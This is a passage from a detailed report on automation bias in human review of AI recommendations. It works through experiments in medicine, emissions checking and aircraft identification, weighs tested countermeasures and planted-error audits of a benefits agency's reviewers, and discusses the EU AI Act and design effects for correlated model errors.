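An estimate counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one type of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (6.8%), an expert who had been right without the model switched to the wrong side of 25%, where the model's estimate also fell. The confidence interval for this rate is about 5% to 9% if the estimates are independent, but it should be somewhat wider because each expert made 20 of them. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates from 6% to 11%.

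The 7% rate can't be compared directly with the mammography results because its denominator is all 560 estimates, including those where the model was right and experts had no wrong output to follow. If the model was wrong on five of the 20 images, those images would account for 140 estimates, and the 38 cases would be 27% of them. If it was wrong on only three, the rate would be 45%. Neither rate includes experts who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong.

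The count of 38 changes could also be too high as a measure of automation bias. Every expert worked alone first and with the model second, and no group repeated the task without it. People who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes give different answers anyway, so some of the 38 changes may have happened without the model.

The model moved 38 estimates from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. Yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage shrank, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. This can happen because a small change in an estimate matters much more near a threshold than elsewhere. Benefits decisions also have thresholds, such as a savings limit. An agency that measured only how close its officers' estimates were to applicants' true savings could report an improvement even if officers placed more applicants on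 the wrong side of the limit.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. They fitted a regression in which the final estimate depends on the expert's own earlier estimate and on the model's:

> final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × model's estimate

The experts gave nearly equal weight to their own estimates and the model's. A pathologist who would have estimated 20% alone but saw the model's estimate of 40% would end up near 30%, crossing the 25% threshold without accepting the model's figure. This influence would be easy to miss in an agency's records, because a case counts as an override when the officer changes the output.

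With the countdown, the weights moved to 0.50 and 0.48, so time pressure made the experts rely more on the model. The number of overturned estimates was 19 both with and without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues argue that the countdown made these errors more severe, because they were on average 27.8 points from the truth instead of 19.4. With so few estimates, the interval for that difference runs from roughly −4 to 21 points, so it could easily be due to chance. More experienced participants relied on the model less. Those who felt more confident while using the model relied on it more, which suggests that a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign of careful review.

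### Easy and hard errors

The kind of error can matter more than the kind of reviewer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers in the US check figures for greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value that was correct "according to the AI", and decided whether it really was. The researchers had written the values themselves and copied the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Four of the last seven values were wrong. The workers' success depended on what was wrong with them:

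| Type of error | Share of workers' checks that caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled or invented number | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| A number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

In a benefits office, these errors would roughly correspond to a mistyped income, an income from the wrong month and a misapplied rule. If half of the model's errors were mistyped incomes and half were misapplied rules, and officers caught each type at the same rate as these workers, they would catch about 57% of the errors. If nine-tenths were misapplied rules and the rest mistyped incomes, they would catch 36%. A new version of the model that mistyped fewer incomes could therefore lower the catch rate, even if the officers worked as carefully as before.

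With so many workers, sampling error is under two percentage points. A more serious limit is that there were only ten tables, so each type of error appeared in a few at most, and the 31% may partly reflect one confusing table. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so workers who missed the rule-based errors may have trusted the AI or may not have understood the rules. On one table the AI's figure was correct, but workers had to know two ways of counting emissions from electricity to recognise this, and only 21% of answers were right.

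Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three other features of the task. Workers who had to enter the right value whenever they called a suggestion wrong rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so the extra effort mainly changed which mistakes they made. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this gap disappeared once the analysis controlled for differences among the workers. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, although Dratsch and colleagues had started with correct suggestions to build trust.

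Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the about 1,230 workers who had answered questions about AI at least a week earlier, those with favourable views missed more errors. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so they may go along with something else, such as a general readiness to agree. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views.

### Evidence of the opposite error

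In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its shape. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

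In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues classify 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice, though all four figures need careful interpretation.

The cadets' 3.9% is 20 out of 516 trials. That total is almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%), so it includes rounds in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets (interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), both about twice the headline figures.

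The 44.4% figure is harder to accept. It represents 229 of the 516 trials, but only about 258 trials can have contained correct advice, so cadets would have had to reject correct advice nearly 90% of the time. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the person switched to it, and in practice rounds cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly without advice. Most of the 229 "rejections" therefore probably came from cadets who already had the right answer. The experiment is good evidence that people seldom give up an answer for a wrong recommendation when they committed to the answer first and can check it with their own eyes, but it is much weaker evidence of algorithm aversion.

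The corrected 8.3% still understates the miss rate because it leaves out people who were wrong before they saw the advice and whose error the advice then confirmed. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as during practice, 23% were already wrong, and about 8% more became wrong by switching. The final answer would then be wrong in about 31% of the trials with wrong advice, eight times the published 3.9%. Members of the public got only 52% right during practice, little better than guessing, and the same calculation gives them a miss rate of about 66%. Lack of skill accounts for most of that figure, and automation bias for much less.

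Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task and knew more about AI than the public, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public did.

The cadets changed their answers at similar rates whether the advice was labelled as coming from the AI (6.5% of cases) or the analyst (6.1%). Roy, Rashid and Mia describe a similar result from Gaube and colleagues, who found that wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to any adviser. If so, telling an agency's officers that the model's recommendations came from a colleague might bring no improvement. DWP instead removes the advice by withholding the score altogether.

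### Experts on their own tasks

Critics of this research often point out that many participants have no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) offers some support for that view. It counts nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the studies that found it used online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker where experts worked on problems from their own field, and all four studies without evidence of automation bias were of this type. The counts are approximate, since the list of nine names one study twice and the breakdown adds up to ten.

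Counting studies in this way gives a small, inconclusive study as much weight as a large one, and a small study may fail to find an effect only because it has low power. The explanation is also incomplete, because radiologists grade mammograms for a living, and those in the study by Dratsch and colleagues still followed most of the wrong suggestions. The Pakistani physicians were also doing their usual job, diagnosing patients.

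How easily people can verify an output may explain more. A cadet can compare an aircraft's tail with a picture in a guide, but a radiologist has no guide that settles a BI-RADS category. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that complex verification contributes to automation bias even when people have only one task. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, as Kahn and colleagues summarise it, found that the most effective designs make people verify outputs independently. If so, a benefits officer would catch a wrong payslip figure more reliably than a wrong judgment about whether two people share a household. None of the experiments here varied only the ease of checking, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

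### Evidence from clinical practice

Studies of real work avoid the artificial setting, but they usually don't track which outputs were wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot, PreA, during actual medical consultations. A statistical classifier performed close to chance at distinguishing the clinical notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who didn't, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians weren't directly adopting the chatbot's output.

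The result makes wholesale copying less likely, but it is weak evidence of how physicians respond to PreA's errors, because the trial did not identify cases in which PreA was wrong and check what the physicians did next. If PreA was usually right, notes from both groups would look alike whether physicians checked its output or trusted it blindly. Rare but serious mistakes would hardly affect a comparison of all the notes.

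A population study by Fenton and colleagues, which Roy, Rashid and Mia also summarise, found that mammography was less accurate with computer-aided detection than without it, with an AUROC of 0.871 compared with 0.919. The 0.871 figure reflects the combined performance of the radiologists and the software, so it includes the effects of any useful prompts as well as the misleading ones. It shows that giving experts software can worsen results in ordinary use, but it does not provide a catch rate.

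### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

A reader who wanted a single number might average the 3.9%, the 7%, the 14 points and the rest. The result would be meaningless, because the experiments measured different things. Suppose the agency ran its own experiment with 1,000 applications and planted a wrong recommendation in 300 of them. Officers working alone would decide 240 of those 300 correctly. With the wrong recommendation on screen, they decide only 150 correctly, all of them among the 240. They also decide 90% of cases correctly when the recommendation is right. Each row below describes this same experiment, and the last column shows the annual estimate if the agency mistook the figure for its miss rate:

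| What the agency might report | Result | Estimated wrongful refusals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that officers missed | 50% | 1,000 |
| Drop compared with right recommendations | 40 points | 800 |
| Right answers that officers gave up | 37.5% | 750 |
| Drop compared with working alone | 30 points | 600 |
| Drop in average accuracy over all 1,000 cases | 12 points | 240 |
| Right answers given up, as a share of all cases | 9% | 180 |

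Only the top row gives the miss rate. Rosbach and colleagues report the kind of figure in the bottom row, and the 12-point drop resembles the main result of the Pakistani trial. An agency that used either figure in its formula would underestimate the harm by a factor of four or more.

Relative figures are also hard to interpret without the baseline error rate, which depends on the difficulty of the cases. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. If clinicians working alone erred in 10% of cases, that would raise their error rate to 12.6%, and if they erred in 40%, it would rise to about 50%.

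Catch rates would depend on how often the system was wrong even if the experiments all defined them the same way. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main mammography cases, half of the vignettes in the flawed set and four of the seven emissions tables that counted. The agency's model is wrong in 2% of all cases and in about one in ten of its recommended refusals. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. If that applies to benefits officers, experiments in which the system is often wrong will overstate how vigilant reviewers are at work.

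### From the laboratory to the office

Other differences between an experiment and a workplace could raise or lower the catch rate. Nobody in these experiments lost an income or a course of treatment because of a wrong answer. Beck and colleagues' workers earned £1.95 for the task, and the cadets earned 0.1% of the points on a course. An officer who knows that a family depends on the decision may take more care. Workload and targets can have the opposite effect. Rosbach and colleagues point out that clinicians' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases, which a ten-second countdown reproduces poorly.

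Participants in an experiment know that someone is studying their decisions, which probably makes them more alert. They also have little time to learn how a system usually performs. After a year, one officer might know that the model often misreads statements from a particular bank and catch nearly all of those errors, while another might have seen hundreds of sound recommendations in a row and stopped checking them. An experiment lasting an hour or two can't show which is more common.

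Planted errors may also fall on different kinds of cases than real errors do. A researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy case, where a careful person will spot it, but a real model makes more of its errors on complex cases, which officers also find hard. An experiment that spread its errors evenly over all cases would therefore overestimate the catch rate, even with the same officers and the same model.

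The agency can still use these results to check its own assumption. Where an experiment allows a rough catch rate, the values run from about 20% to 82%, and only misspelled or invented numbers in the emissions tables reach the agency's 80%. An organisation that assumes 80% without testing its own reviewers is therefore assuming that they do as well as people did on the easiest errors in any of these experiments. The 40% in the previous section's example is well inside the range. The table gives the rates with the design behind each one:

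| Study | Participants and task | Wrong outputs | Comparison | Main result | Rough catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians, six vignettes | 3 of 6, planted | A group with unaltered advice | Score lower by 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) | 54% to 62%, if all the harm fell on the flawed vignettes |
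| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, 50 mammograms | 12 of the last 40, planted | The same readers with right suggestions | Correct ratings fell by 37 to 60 points | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Nine readers, 20 brain scans | False alarms on some scans | The same readers without AI | Inexperienced readers' unremarkable ratings fell from 19 to 7 of 30 | 23% to 63%, rising with experience |
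| AuntMinnie | Radiologists reading mammograms | Cancers that the AI left unmarked | Sensitivity without the misleading prompts | Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% | 39% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts, 20 images | The model's own errors | The same experts alone, two weeks earlier | 38 of 560 estimates went from right to wrong | Unknown, since the 560 include right outputs |
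| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers, ten tables | 4 of the last 7, planted | None without AI | Success depended on the type of error | 31% to 82% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public, aircraft images | About half, at random | Participants' own first answers | With wrong advice, 8.3% of cadets' answers (4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% of the public's (15.0% to 21.3%) switched to it | About 69% for cadets and 34% for the public, if first answers were as accurate as in practice |

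## Changes to the review process that have been tested

If officers catch 40% of the model's errors, the agency should expect 1,200 wrongful refusals a year. Raising the catch rate to 60% would prevent 400 of them without any change to the model. But a change that makes officers more sceptical can also make them overturn correct recommendations. If they overturned 5% of the model's 19,000 correct refusals, the agency would start paying 950 ineligible people each year. A good test of a change measures both effects and the extra time reviewers need.

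### Confidence signals

A behavioural nudge changes how people see their options without removing any. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Much like the first Pakistani trial, it used six written cases with optional recommendations, in this case from ChatGPT-5.1. Unlike in that trial, every physician received three recommendations with planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

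According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average rating set the colour of a light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. Both groups worked in sessions of about 75 minutes, so the nudge did not require longer sessions. The score averages over sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't measure how often a red or orange light led physicians to reject good advice.

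The lights may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, but in ordinary use GPT-5.1 would rate its own mistakes, and it may be confident in many of them. Suppose the agency's officers would catch 75% of errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green, because a green light reassures them. If 70% of the errors were marked red and the rest green, officers would catch 58.5% of them (0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 20%). If only a quarter were marked red, they would catch about 34%, less than the 40% they caught without any lights.

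### Deciding before seeing the output

An agency can ask officers to read the file and record a decision before they see the model's recommendation. This stops them from accepting a refusal without looking at the evidence, though they may still change a correct decision after seeing the recommendation.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how well people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer with a probability, questioned a chatbot about it for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right.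 It had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

Participants moved towards the chatbot's answer even when it was wrong. On average, someone who had given the chatbot's answer a 50% chance of being right would have raised that to about 69% after the conversation if the answer was wrong, and to about 82% if it was right. On the questions that the chatbot had got wrong, 72 of the 192 final answers were correct (37.5%, with an interval of about 31% to 45%), while guessing would have got about half right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation.

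Everyone in this study answered first, so it does not measure how much deciding first helps. It does show that deciding first can be weak protection for people who know little themselves, like these participants, whose first answers were right only 55% of the time. The West Point cadets also answered first, but they could check an aircraft's shape for themselves, and they seldom switched to wrong advice. Benefits officers who can decide most cases unaided are probably more like the cadets, except on the complex cases where the model makes most of its errors.

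Reviewers who decide before seeing a system's advice can also benefit less from good advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came early but hardly helped once physicians had formed a hypothesis.

The extra time is easier to estimate. If an officer needs 20 minutes to decide a case from scratch and five to review a recommendation, deciding all 21,000 recommended refusals first would take an extra 5,250 hours a year. But officers would soon realise that the model had recommended refusal in every case they decided this way. Mixing in an equal number of recommended approvals would prevent this but double the extra time to 10,500 hours. DWP's random sample of low-risk requests could help in the same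 way, because the model didn't rate every referred request as high-risk.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether it helps to read arguments for both possible answers. Half of the participants read such arguments, written by a language model, before the conversation. They moved less towards the chatbot's answer and did better when it was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but their improvement over their first answers was not significantly larger. There was also no clear evidence that they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they may have become more sceptical of some good advice too.

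Doing more research doesn't necessarily correct a wrong belief either. In the second study, participants could check a language model's answers online, and half of them also received guidance from the model on how to check. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. An officer who looks for evidence after reading a recommendation may mostly find reasons to agree with it.

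### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

One simple change is to tell reviewers that the system makes mistakes. In *Check the Box!* (2023), Kupfer and colleagues tested such a warning on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated all ten. The researchers built three errors into each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and failed to recognise a third applicant's academic title.

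One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check. A third read that EU data protection law made them responsible for verifying the ratings and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards.

| Group | Detail pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of five, first job | Correct choices out of five, second job |
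|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Error warning | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility reminder | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning made people check more but did not significantly improve their choices. In the second job, the only activity that clearly increased was reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the errors were visible only on other pages. A general warning doesn't indicate where to look. The warning also made people rate their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs, so an agency that relied on its officers' opinions could conclude that the warning had worked.

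The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. For the first job, the interval for the warning's benefit runs from about −0.1 to 0.7 correct choices. A benefit at the upper end would remove most of the control group's 0.9 mistakes. For the second job, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.3.

Reminding participants of their responsibility had no clear effect on their checking or choices, even though they reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in any experiment already expect someone to evaluate them. They also cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they decided, but not for the outcome. On that evidence, an agency would do better to ask officers which documents they checked than to remind them that the decision is theirs.

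Other studies give more support to training. In one that Kupfer and colleagues describe, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Crews in that study were as susceptible to the bias as individuals. In other studies, people relied less on a system after experiencing its errors during training.

### Explanations

An explanation can help a reviewer if it is easier to check than the output itself. For example, the explanation for a benefits model's recommendation to refuse a claim might be that a particular payslip shows £2,140 a month. The officer can open that payslip and check the figure. An explanation such as "irregular income pattern" gives the officer nothing to check but may still make the recommendation more persuasive.

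Spitzer and colleagues compared three formats in an experiment with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place:

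| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists who followed a right diagnosis | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | 25% to 31% | 81% to 90% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | 63% to 80% | 75% to 88% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 30% | 91% to 94% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

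For the list, the columns on right and wrong diagnoses refer to the first entry. The ranges arise because radiologists followed a diagnosis at different rates depending on whether its explanation was correct.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, which Spitzer and colleagues attribute mainly to radiologists' improved ability to judge the output. Their figures support this explanation only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. Much of the gain over the bare diagnosis could have come from GPT-4 being right more often and from radiologists accepting more of its right answers. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, but it made no significant difference when they kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or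 wrong in every format.

Arguments for both sides helped some of Recchia and colleagues' participants, but GPT-4's list of diagnoses did badly even though it also offered alternatives. Recchia and colleagues' participants always saw the right answer and an argument for it. GPT-4's list put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, and in four of those it did not include the right one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people stop considering other options because a list of five looks complete.

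The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants were less accurate when given wrong recommendations with simple explanations. Explanations also take time to read. In the radiology experiment, they averaged about 190 to 210 words, three times the length of the plain output. An agency that wants to use explanations should measure how often officers follow wrong recommendations with and without them. Officers' opinions are a poor guide, since the radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful.

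### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some in their normal work. The agency would take applications from people it knows to be entitled, attach a recommendation to refuse, and place them among the real cases. If it plants 200 and officers correct 150, the miss rate is 25%. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/200), about 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 31%.

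With the model's error rate fixed at 2%, the formula gives:

> 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 500 wrongful refusals a year

The interval for the miss rate allows for about 380 to 620. It includes the agency's original assumption of 20%, so this test would not contradict that assumption, but it would rule out a miss rate of 60%. The agency should spread the errors across its staff, because giving 200 errors to five officers would mainly measure the miss rate of those five.

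An officer who overturned every refusal would score 100% on such a test. The agency should therefore add refusals it knows to be correct. If officers overturned 10 of 200 of these, or 5%, then at that rate they would overturn 950 of the year's 19,000 correct refusals.

The result also depends on which errors the agency plants. Suppose 120 of the 200 planted errors were misread figures, of which officers caught 108 (90%), and 80 were misapplied rules, of which they caught 42 (52.5%). If misapplied rules make up 70% of the model's real errors, the expected catch rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 52.5%, or about 64%. The agency would then expect about 725 wrongful refusals a year instead of 500.

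The best test material is errors that the model has already made, including both those that officers corrected at the time and those that emerged on appeal. The corrected errors are likely to be easier to spot than average, so a test that used only those would be too easy. Using only errors that emerged on appeal would make the test too hard, because an officer missed each of them.

Officers may recognise planted cases, for example because a fictional applicant has no history in other government records. They may also become more alert if the test makes errors more common. If the model produces 2,000 errors a year, spreading 200 more over the year would change little, but adding them all in one week would make errors several times as frequent as usual. The agency can tell officers that tests take place without saying when, and let them mark any case they suspect is planted. If they catch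 a much larger share of the planted errors they marked than of those they didn't, the overall catch rate probably overestimates the share of real errors they catch.

Errors that officers miss during the test must not affect applicants. If the 200 applications belonged to people waiting for a decision and the results took effect, the test would cause 50 wrongful refusals. Using copies of closed cases with altered names and dates is safer. The agency can tag the copies in a register that officers cannot see, block all letters and payment changes for them, and keep them out of its statistics and future training data. If it has to use a live application, another team should decide the real claim separately so that the applicant doesn't wait longer.

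Kupfer and colleagues also propose planted errors as a remedy, but they did not test the idea. The organisation would point out each error a reviewer missed, which might keep reviewers alert. However, regular planting would make it harder to know how reviewers perform without it.

### Blind second review

A blind second review measures how well officers catch the model's real errors. The agency draws a random sample of the cases that the model recommended refusing. The sample includes cases where officers overturned the recommendation, because final refusals alone would show how many errors officers missed but not how many they caught. A second officer decides each case from the documents, without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision, and a senior officer settles any disagreement.

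The model would be wrong in about 95 of 1,000 such cases. If officers missed 24 of those errors, the miss rate would again be 25%, but the interval would be wider, from about 17% to 35%. The second decisions would take about 330 hours at 20 minutes a case. Reviewing 200 planted errors at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, plus the time to prepare them.

The second officer also makes mistakes, and an error that both officers miss looks like a correct refusal. Suppose the second officer misses 20% of the model's errors. If those misses are independent of the first officer's, the measured miss rate is about 21% instead of 25%. If both officers struggle with the same cases and the second officer's 19 misses are all among the first officer's 24, the second review finds only five of the first officer's misses, and the measured rate is about 7%. Planted errors avoid this problem because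 the agency knows the right answer in advance. An agency can combine the two methods by using second reviews to learn what real errors look like and then planting similar ones.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. The EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

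Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the AI Act's awareness requirement is weak. It applies to the provider, but the bias appears in the deployer's workplace, where the provider does not set workloads or targets. It is also hard to enforce, because proving that automation bias affected a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. They also note that the European Parliament had called for safety by design and appropriate training to overcome the bias, and that the Act's recitals no longer explicitly recognise the risk.

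The experiments partly support this criticism. Physicians in the first Pakistani trial did worse when the advice was wrong, despite their training, and the recruiters who read a warning checked more but did not choose better. But instruction or experience of errors helped in other studies, which is a reason to keep the requirement. It is also inexpensive and applies to very different kinds of systems, and a reviewer who has never heard of the problem has little reason to look for it. Awareness is only part of Article 14, which also requires oversight to be effective.

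A September 2025 analysis by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which offers no legal interpretation, draws on work by Sterz and colleagues to list four conditions for effective oversight in practice: reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. Its example of oversight without these conditions is a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories of support from 2014 to 2019. Advisers could formally change a category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Greater awareness of automation bias would not have given those advisers the time or permission to change categories.

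Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. Such a standard could require deployers to measure the share of errors their reviewers catch. Planted errors would also make automation bias easier to prove, at least for decisions with a clear right answer, because an inspector could compare reviewers' decisions with the correct ones.

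## Correlated errors within one system

The agency calculated its interval of 1.6% to 2.4% as if its 5,000 test cases were independent. But errors often share a cause. An office may scan documents badly, the model may misread a new form, or a payroll company may send figures for the wrong month. The model is then more likely to be wrong on every application that involves that office, form or payroll company, and each further error of the same kind adds less information than the first.

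### The design effect

Suppose the agency has several hundred offices and took its test cases from 100 of them, 50 from each. In 90 of these offices, the model is wrong on 1% of cases. The other ten still use an old paper form, and the model is wrong on 11% of cases there. The agency would expect 100 errors in total, 45 from the first group and 55 from the second. If the sample had included seven offices with the old form, it would expect about 85 errors, and with 13 it would expect 115. This variation adds to the ordinary sampling error within each office. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes the same two sources of variation in animals sampled from farms.

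The intra-cluster correlation measures how alike cases from one group are. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines it as the share of total variance that lies between groups. The variance between the offices is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.10² = 0.0009, and the total variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the correlation is about 0.05.

When *m* results from one office have correlation *ρ*, each of them is correlated with *m* − 1 others. The variance of their average is therefore larger than that of *m* independent results by this factor:

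> design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

The formula works for right-or-wrong outcomes if the groups are the same size, according to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*. If the sizes differ, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average size when they vary little, or the largest size to be cautious.

For the agency, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 49 = 3.45. Dividing 5,000 by 3.45 gives an effective sample size of about 1,450. The 95% interval widens to about 1.3% to 2.7%, or 260 to 540 wrongful refusals a year instead of 320 to 480. The narrower interval's real coverage is about 71%.

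The same 5,000 cases can carry very different amounts of information:

| Offices | Cases from each | Within-office correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 3,450 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 1.49 | 3,360 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 1,450 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.20 | 10.8 | 460 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.05 | 25.95 | 190 |

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most intra-cluster correlations fall between 0 and 0.20. That range is very wide, and the correlation among a benefits model's errors may fall outside it. The agency can estimate its own value by comparing the observed variance with the variance expected from independent cases. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* did this for records from Australian general practice, calculating the design effect and then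 solving the formula for *ρ*.

Adding cases from the same offices soon helps very little. Another 50 from each would double the test set to 10,000 but raise the effective sample size only from 1,450 to 1,680. No number of cases from those 100 offices could raise it above 100/0.05 = 2,000. Drawing the 5,000 extra cases from 100 new offices instead would raise it to 2,900. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* explains that if every result within an office is the same, the effective sample size equals the number of offices.

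This correction accounts for differences between the offices tested and those left out. If the agency had only 100 offices and tested each in proportion to its workload, differences between offices would not make this year's overall rate less certain. Forms and software versions are harder to cover because some don't exist yet. If the 5,000 cases came in on four versions of a form, 1,250 on each, a correlation of 0.01 between errors on the same version would reduce the effective sample size to about 370 for an estimate meant to cover future versions too. All 5,000 cases also went through one version of the model, so the test can't measure how much error rates vary between model versions.

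Reports that cover overlapping periods also repeat evidence. If an agency publishes a 12-month error rate every month, each figure shares 11 months of cases with the one before. In *Quantification of Margin of Conservatism Category C*, a Deutsche Bundesbank discussion paper, Wosnitza (2026) derives a formula for the uncertainty of an average of such overlapping rates. If errors in different months are independent, the formula implies that 60 of these monthly figures contain about as much information as five separate annual figures.

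### A clean record can be shared luck

The design effect multiplies a variance, so it can't widen the standard-error interval for a group with no observed errors, whose estimated variance is zero. Using the effective sample size in the rule of three gives a rough upper bound, but a more exact bound requires a model of how errors occur together. Banks have such a model because some of their safest borrowers go years without defaulting on a loan.

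In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) consider 800 borrowers, none of whom defaulted during a year. The bank rates 100 of them A, 400 B and 300 C, and the method assumes only that A borrowers are no riskier than B borrowers, and B no riskier than C. The upper bound on C's default rate uses only the 300 C borrowers. The bound for A uses all 800, because A's default rate can be at most equal to those of B and C. If defaults are independent, each bound comes from the calculation behind the rule of three.

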